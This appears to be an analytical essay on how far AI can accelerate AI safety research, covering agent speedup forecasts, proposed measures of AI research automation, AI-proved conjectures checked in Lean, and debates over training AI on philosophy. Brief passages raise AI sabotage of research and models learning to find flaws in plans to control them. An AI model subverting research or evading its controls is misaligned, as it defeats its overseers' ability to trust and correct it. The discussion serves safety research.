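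The author forecast that 6 to 12 months of better tools, with no improvement in AI itself, could speed this work up 3x to 5x compared with a year earlier. Many agents would run the cycle several times and give people a short list of results and ideas. The author didn't expect the agents' ideas to be good, but thought one might help a researcher see the underlying problem. Slightly more capable models that were still safe to use might raise the speedup to 10x.

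Two months later, the author cut the forecast to between 1.5x and 2x. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Training runs that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the measurements were harder to interpret. More of the work was thinking carefully about which experiment to run next.

This could happen even if the tools work just as well, as in this invented example. Suppose a cycle on toy models takes half an hour of training and 3.5 hours of human work, and agents save 3 of those hours of work. The cycle shrinks from 4 hours to 1, a 4x speedup. Now suppose a cycle on real models takes 3 hours of training and 5 hours of human work. If agents save the same 3 hours, the cycle shrinks from 8 hours to 5, a 1.6x speedup.

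The author still thinks that the original 3x to 5x was right for the work as it was then, and that their expectations before the first forecast had been too low, though by less than they thought when they made it. One commenter was more doubtful. They agreed that researchers waste a lot of time on routine chores, but didn't find the chores easy to automate, and thought better research infrastructure would help more than handing work to agents.

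Both forecasts were one person's guesses about future tools, and AI has improved a lot since, so the reason for the cut is more useful than the numbers. Anthropic's August agents also relied on short training runs, so their results come from the part of the work where this researcher expected the largest gains. A safety team that has to confirm its findings on production models should expect a smaller speedup, unless it can run many slow experiments at once.

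### What companies should measure

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how much AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. They point out that nobody knows whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams, or how often AI's mistakes get past human reviewers. The measures below would help a safety forecast most.

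| Measure | What it would tell a forecaster | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | Quality of AI labor in each kind of research | Many published results, mostly on software engineering |
| Staff reports of speedups, by team | Whether safety teams gain as much as others | Overall figures from Anthropic; researchers' views from OpenAI |
| How researchers divide their time | How much of the work still needs people | OpenAI's November 2026 figures |
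| Where computing power goes | The safety share | Anthropic's figures for one week in July |
| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Growth of AI labor relative to human labor | OpenAI's figures on agent use relative to labor costs |
| Defects in AI's work, by how closely people checked it | How far to discount AI's output | Companies would have to start tagging and tracking AI's work |
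| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How far to discount for sabotage | Companies would first have to define an attempt and build ways to detect it |

OpenAI has published the most about how its researchers work. Its November report covers agent use, researchers' time and opinions, code, experiments and the company's own capabilities index. But counts of activity can grow much faster than research does. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. At $22 per agent-hour, the rate in Anthropic's April experiment, that would pay for more than 40 agents running for 24 hours.

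Chan and colleagues also want experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same research tasks. These would take a lot of effort, for some of the reasons METR discovered. They say the easiest way to compare safety research with capabilities research is to test AI on tasks from both and ask staff in both about their speedups. Anthropic already surveys its researchers, so it would mainly have to report the answers by team. Staff would probably still overestimate their own speed. But if safety researchers and other researchers exaggerate by about the same factor, the ratio between their answers would be more accurate than either answer, and a forecaster could use it to adjust the much better data on capabilities research.

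## What AI results in mathematics imply for theoretical safety work

The January 2026 forecast put alignment theory last of its ten research fields. By the end of November, AI had solved several famous mathematical problems that many people had expected to take it decades. How much this implies about safety theory depends on how much of that theory researchers can state as theorems.

### What AI proved in autumn 2026

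The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the primes are spread. In the summer, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof made with Claude.

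*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he steered the work toward combining two ideas that had appeared in a simplified setting, and Claude then went far ahead. The timeline runs from an OpenAI result on October 6 to the proof on November 16, about six weeks later. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.

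3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, was that any algorithm's exponent must grow in proportion to *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly. Claude found the core algorithm with no human intervention, according to the Chinese news report *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (新智元, 2026). OpenAI announced its own refutation at almost the same time.

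VP ≠ VNP is about two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs for larger tables too. Computers can find large determinants quickly, but in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no short sequence of additions and multiplications could give the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of rows *n*, such as *n*^100. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a second proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker bound.

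The clearest figures for AI labor come from OpenAI's September proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. The Next Web reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost at "millions of dollars". The agents' total running time was about 880,000 hours, or 440 working years, though an hour of running time is not the same as an hour of human work. At the $22 per agent-hour of Anthropic's April experiment, the proof would have cost about $19 million, so a billion dollars would pay for about 50 such efforts. The agent-hours may leave out human ideas, because other mathematicians were working on closely related problems and the credit is in dispute.

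Human input varied widely. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a comparison between Alpöge's months of guided work and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Aaronson describes a case in between, a faster method for a classic network problem. Its three human authors wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, which they then checked and simplified.

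Forecasters failed to predict most of these results. The forecasting site Metaculus's estimate for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s in July, and it was still 2035 just before the announcement. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch recalls thinking in January that the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about approximate solutions, would take another 10 to 20 years. OpenAI released a proof in October.

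Companies publicize their successes, so these results don't show how often AI fails. The companies may also have chosen problems that happened to suit AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the Riemann hypothesis makes this explanation less likely, because people had named it as a warning sign years in advance.

The results suggest that the January forecast should not have given all of alignment theory a single score. The parts that researchers can state as theorems may now be among the first to speed up, while the rest may still be the last to do so.

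### Why a proof checker makes mathematics trainable

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't*, built an agent that uses language models to propose proofs and Lean to check them. It solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Developers can also train a model by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts its proof, without paying anyone to grade the proofs.

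A reliable check is most valuable when success is rare. If a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, Lean will accept only that attempt, and training on it makes the next success more likely. If the judge is instead a person or another model that accepts the good attempt but also 1 percent of the bad ones, it will accept about 100 bad attempts, so 99 percent of the rewarded work is wrong. More attempts don't lower that share, because the number of accepted mistakes grows as quickly as the number of correct proofs.

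Lean can only check the theorem that someone has written down, which may differ from the one they meant. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks on Alpöge's proof: that the formal statement is correct, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. Computers did most of the work on the last three. The first was easy because experts had already written and vetted a formal version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, whereas a new theorem about AI safety would have no vetted version.

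Small mismatches between Lean formalizations and written mathematics have already appeared. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that OpenAI's Lean statement was correct but covered a weaker bound than the theorem in the paper. Torres describes a paper arguing that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not follow the written one. Neither mismatch makes the Lean theorem false. In safety, though, a formal statement could leave out the failure that people most wanted to prevent.

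### Safety problems that researchers can state as theorems

Ordinary software is the easiest case. Researchers can state exactly what it means for a program never to send data outside a company's network, and an AI can then try to prove that a given program never does. This could make the software around an AI much harder to attack, even if nobody can prove anything about the AI itself.

Some theory about supervising AI also takes this form. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proved that if two AIs debate perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can reach the right answer on a much wider range of questions than researchers think it could answer alone. Real models don't argue perfectly, so researchers would need a further theorem about flawed debaters, and part of the difficulty is deciding what kind of flaws to allow.

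The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, published a conjecture in 2025 that is closer to the autumn's problems. Roughly, if a circuit (a calculation made of simple logical steps) has a certain property that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there should be a short explanation that a computer can check. The researchers hope people could eventually explain surprising behavior in neural networks in a similar way. AI can attack a conjecture like this as it attacked VP ≠ VNP, and even a refutation would be useful, because researchers would then know to try another approach.

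Other safety questions are still far from being stated formally. For example, there is no agreed formal definition of what it means for an AI's values to stay good as it thinks them over. Splitting a neural network into parts that people can understand falls in between, because researchers have several candidate definitions they can test.

None of the major proofs described above solved a safety problem. They show that AI can do formal work of the required difficulty, but not that safety theory has sped up. The effort devoted to safety theory also seems small. A rough AI-generated estimate from May 2026 put total investment in groups building the necessary tools at $105 to $145 million, including $79 million from a single British government program.

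### The case that cheap proofs favor safety

Some safety researchers argued in 2026 that better mathematical ability in AI would help safety research more than capabilities research. Companies make AI stronger mainly by using more chips, finding better data and adjusting existing methods, which often takes no more than college-level mathematics. Alignment theorists, by contrast, try to prove things about agents that nobody has built, and a lack of mathematical skill holds them back.

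Suppose proving theorems takes 40 percent of the time in alignment theory and 5 percent in capabilities research. If AI made proofs instant, alignment theory would speed up about 1.7x and capabilities research only 1.05x. Both shares are invented, but the argument depends only on the first being much larger than the second.

Guarantees are also more valuable in safety research than in capabilities research. Capabilities researchers can try a hundred things and keep whatever works, without knowing why it works, but a safety measure for a very powerful system may have to work the first time. Experiments may be enough if alignment turns out to be easy, but if it is hard, proofs matter most, and they have just become much easier to produce.

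Timing is another argument for theoretical safety work. In May 2026 one supporter expected AI to be better than almost any expert at proving well-specified theorems by early 2027. The AI Futures Project's median date for an Automated Coder was then June 2028. That would leave more than a year in which people could prove things about AI faster than AI improved itself. The autumn results fit the early 2027 date well, but the gap now looks shorter, because Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down. Safety researchers might have months to use this period, and they would need computing power and formal statements ready when it begins.

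### Why the advantage may be smaller

Theory has rarely improved deep learning, the method behind modern AI. A well-known exception is muP, a set of rules for adjusting training as models grow, so that settings chosen on a small model also work on a large one. Supporters of theory argue that developers did without it because they could experiment, which is true but doesn't show that theory would have told them much. Neural networks may be too messy for useful theorems.

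The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how far a theorem can be from practical use. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, while the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. The result overturns a basic assumption of computer science, but this algorithm will never speed up a real calculation. Similarly, a theorem that applies to any "sufficiently large" AI could be correct but useless for the AI that a company wants to release.

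Theory could also help capabilities. A good account of why training finds some solutions and not others might let developers steer models toward safe behavior, but it might also lead to faster training methods. Yudkowsky, whose worry is broader, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. If he is right, mathematical ability may favor safety even though the training method that produced it favors capabilities.

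The hardest objection to answer is that finding the right theorem is itself the conceptual work. Economists and physicists have few exact mathematical problems whose solutions would excite them, because most of the work is in turning a real question into such a problem. One critic of the argument that theory favors safety thought there were basically no well-defined problems whose solutions would help much with advanced AI.

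Supporters answer that fast proofs also make it easier to choose definitions. A researcher who proposes a definition of goal-directed behavior can ask an AI what follows from it, and drop it the same day if it turns out to count thermostats as goal-directed. In the example above, instant proofs speed up alignment theory 1.7x, because the other 60 percent of the time goes to finding the right statements. If quick feedback also halves that time, the speedup rises to 3.3x. To reach 10x, AI would have to do most of the conceptual work too.

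Supporters also think existing mathematics, such as probability theory and logic, can express most safety problems, and that the hard part would be choosing simple models that behave like real AI. AI has no comparable record of founding new fields of mathematics, though people might be slow to notice if it founded one. Companies aim for famous conjectures partly because success is easy to recognize.

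People may also need to understand a proof, not just know that it is correct. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of code, and Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that much would take 20 years at 50 pages per working day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof that a University of Waterloo mathematician wrote with several AI systems in two days. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't prove them.

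An unreadable proof is good enough for some safety work, such as guaranteeing that a company's monitoring software can't be switched off, as long as the proof has been checked and proves the right statement. But it gives little to build on to researchers who want a theory of how AI systems form goals. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, found OpenAI's proof impossible to read without AI help. In Aaronson (2026), a *Shtetl-Optimized* post, Moshkovitz imagines a mathematical world that is "heavenly if you have vision", with AI checking and carrying out people's ideas. That world would be good for the few alignment theorists who have such ideas, but their small number would still limit progress.

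### Philosophy and strategy

Easily produced proofs help little with purely conceptual questions, such as what values an AI should have, how much risk a company may take, and whether a pause in development would do more good than harm. A developer could generate a million essays on these questions and still be unable to identify the best one. The earlier arithmetic about unreliable judges therefore applies fully here.

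In late 2026 safety researchers disagreed about whether to train AI deliberately to reason better about conceptual questions. Supporters argued that AI labor would add little to conceptual research unless AI became good at it before transformative AI arrived. Redwood Research's paper on deferring to AI suggests speeding up AI's progress in the skills that safety research needs, because handing over the work is safer when the AI is less capable overall. Much of this would be unglamorous work, such as recording philosophers' discussions as training data, writing better instructions for AI graders, or building tests of conceptual reasoning.

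Critics fear that training AI to do better conceptual research would also speed up AI capabilities research. AI is unreliable on tasks with no right answer and poor at weighing messy evidence, and both weaknesses slow capabilities research. Fixing them could leave less time for work that AI can't speed up much, such as getting a law passed. Suppose the training doubles the pace of conceptual research but shortens the time before transformative AI from 12 months to 11. Conceptual research then makes 22 months' worth of progress instead of 12, while work that AI can't help with loses a month. If the time shrank to six months, conceptual research would gain nothing and the other work would lose half its time.

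The critics' best example is the instruction "let's think step by step", which began as a simple way to get better answers from a language model and helped inspire the training of models that reason at length. That training made AI much stronger in general. Critics also see a contradiction in some defenses of the plan, which together claim that outsiders can easily improve AI's conceptual reasoning, that this skill overlaps with AI research, and that companies have already found all the easy improvements to AI research.

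Defenders reject the middle claim and think the skills are largely separate. One of them compares philosophy with Ainu, a language of northern Japan that has very few speakers. A speaker could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without improving its ethics in English, because companies have put a lot of effort into ethics in English and almost none into ethics in Ainu. Defenders also report that capabilities researchers usually consider philosophy data too remote from what customers ask for to be very useful. They think the gains from step-by-step reasoning carried over to other tasks unusually widely, and that gains from training on one kind of task normally don't.

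Early attempts at this training offer a little evidence. While building a set of questions on decision theory, the study of rational choice, researchers saw older Claude models justify an action by claiming that 0 is greater than 1. They didn't remember the same models making such mistakes in mathematics. A model may therefore have a skill but fail to use it in an unfamiliar subject. If so, a little training could help a lot without teaching the model anything new. But this is an anecdote about models that are now well outdated.

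The claim that the skills are separate is most convincing for ethics. Deciding what is good is more than predicting what will happen, so getting better at ethics should help little with designing a training method. The claim is less convincing for judgment in general. In Epoch AI's staff test, models had trouble picking out the key findings of their own research, and a model that overcame this would be a better researcher in both fields. Training in strategy carries a different risk, that models might learn skills that are useful for taking over and that companies aren't already training, such as finding flaws in plans to control them. One defender considers this risk more serious than faster AI research.

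Critics also doubt that ability is the main obstacle, because people would have to take much of an AI's conceptual work on trust, and better philosophical reasoning doesn't make an AI trustworthy. These critics would rather work on alignment directly. Defenders reply that models are already aligned enough for ordinary improvements to make them more useful, and that Claude Opus 5.5 helps far more with empirical safety research than Opus 4.1 did. That is a fair point about empirical work, where people can see whether the help was any good, but it is weaker evidence about philosophy.

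Researchers could settle part of the dispute by training a model on philosophy and strategy, then measuring whether it had improved at AI research, for which many automatic tests exist. Measuring whether it had improved at philosophy would be much harder, because the graders would need the same judgment the training was meant to teach.
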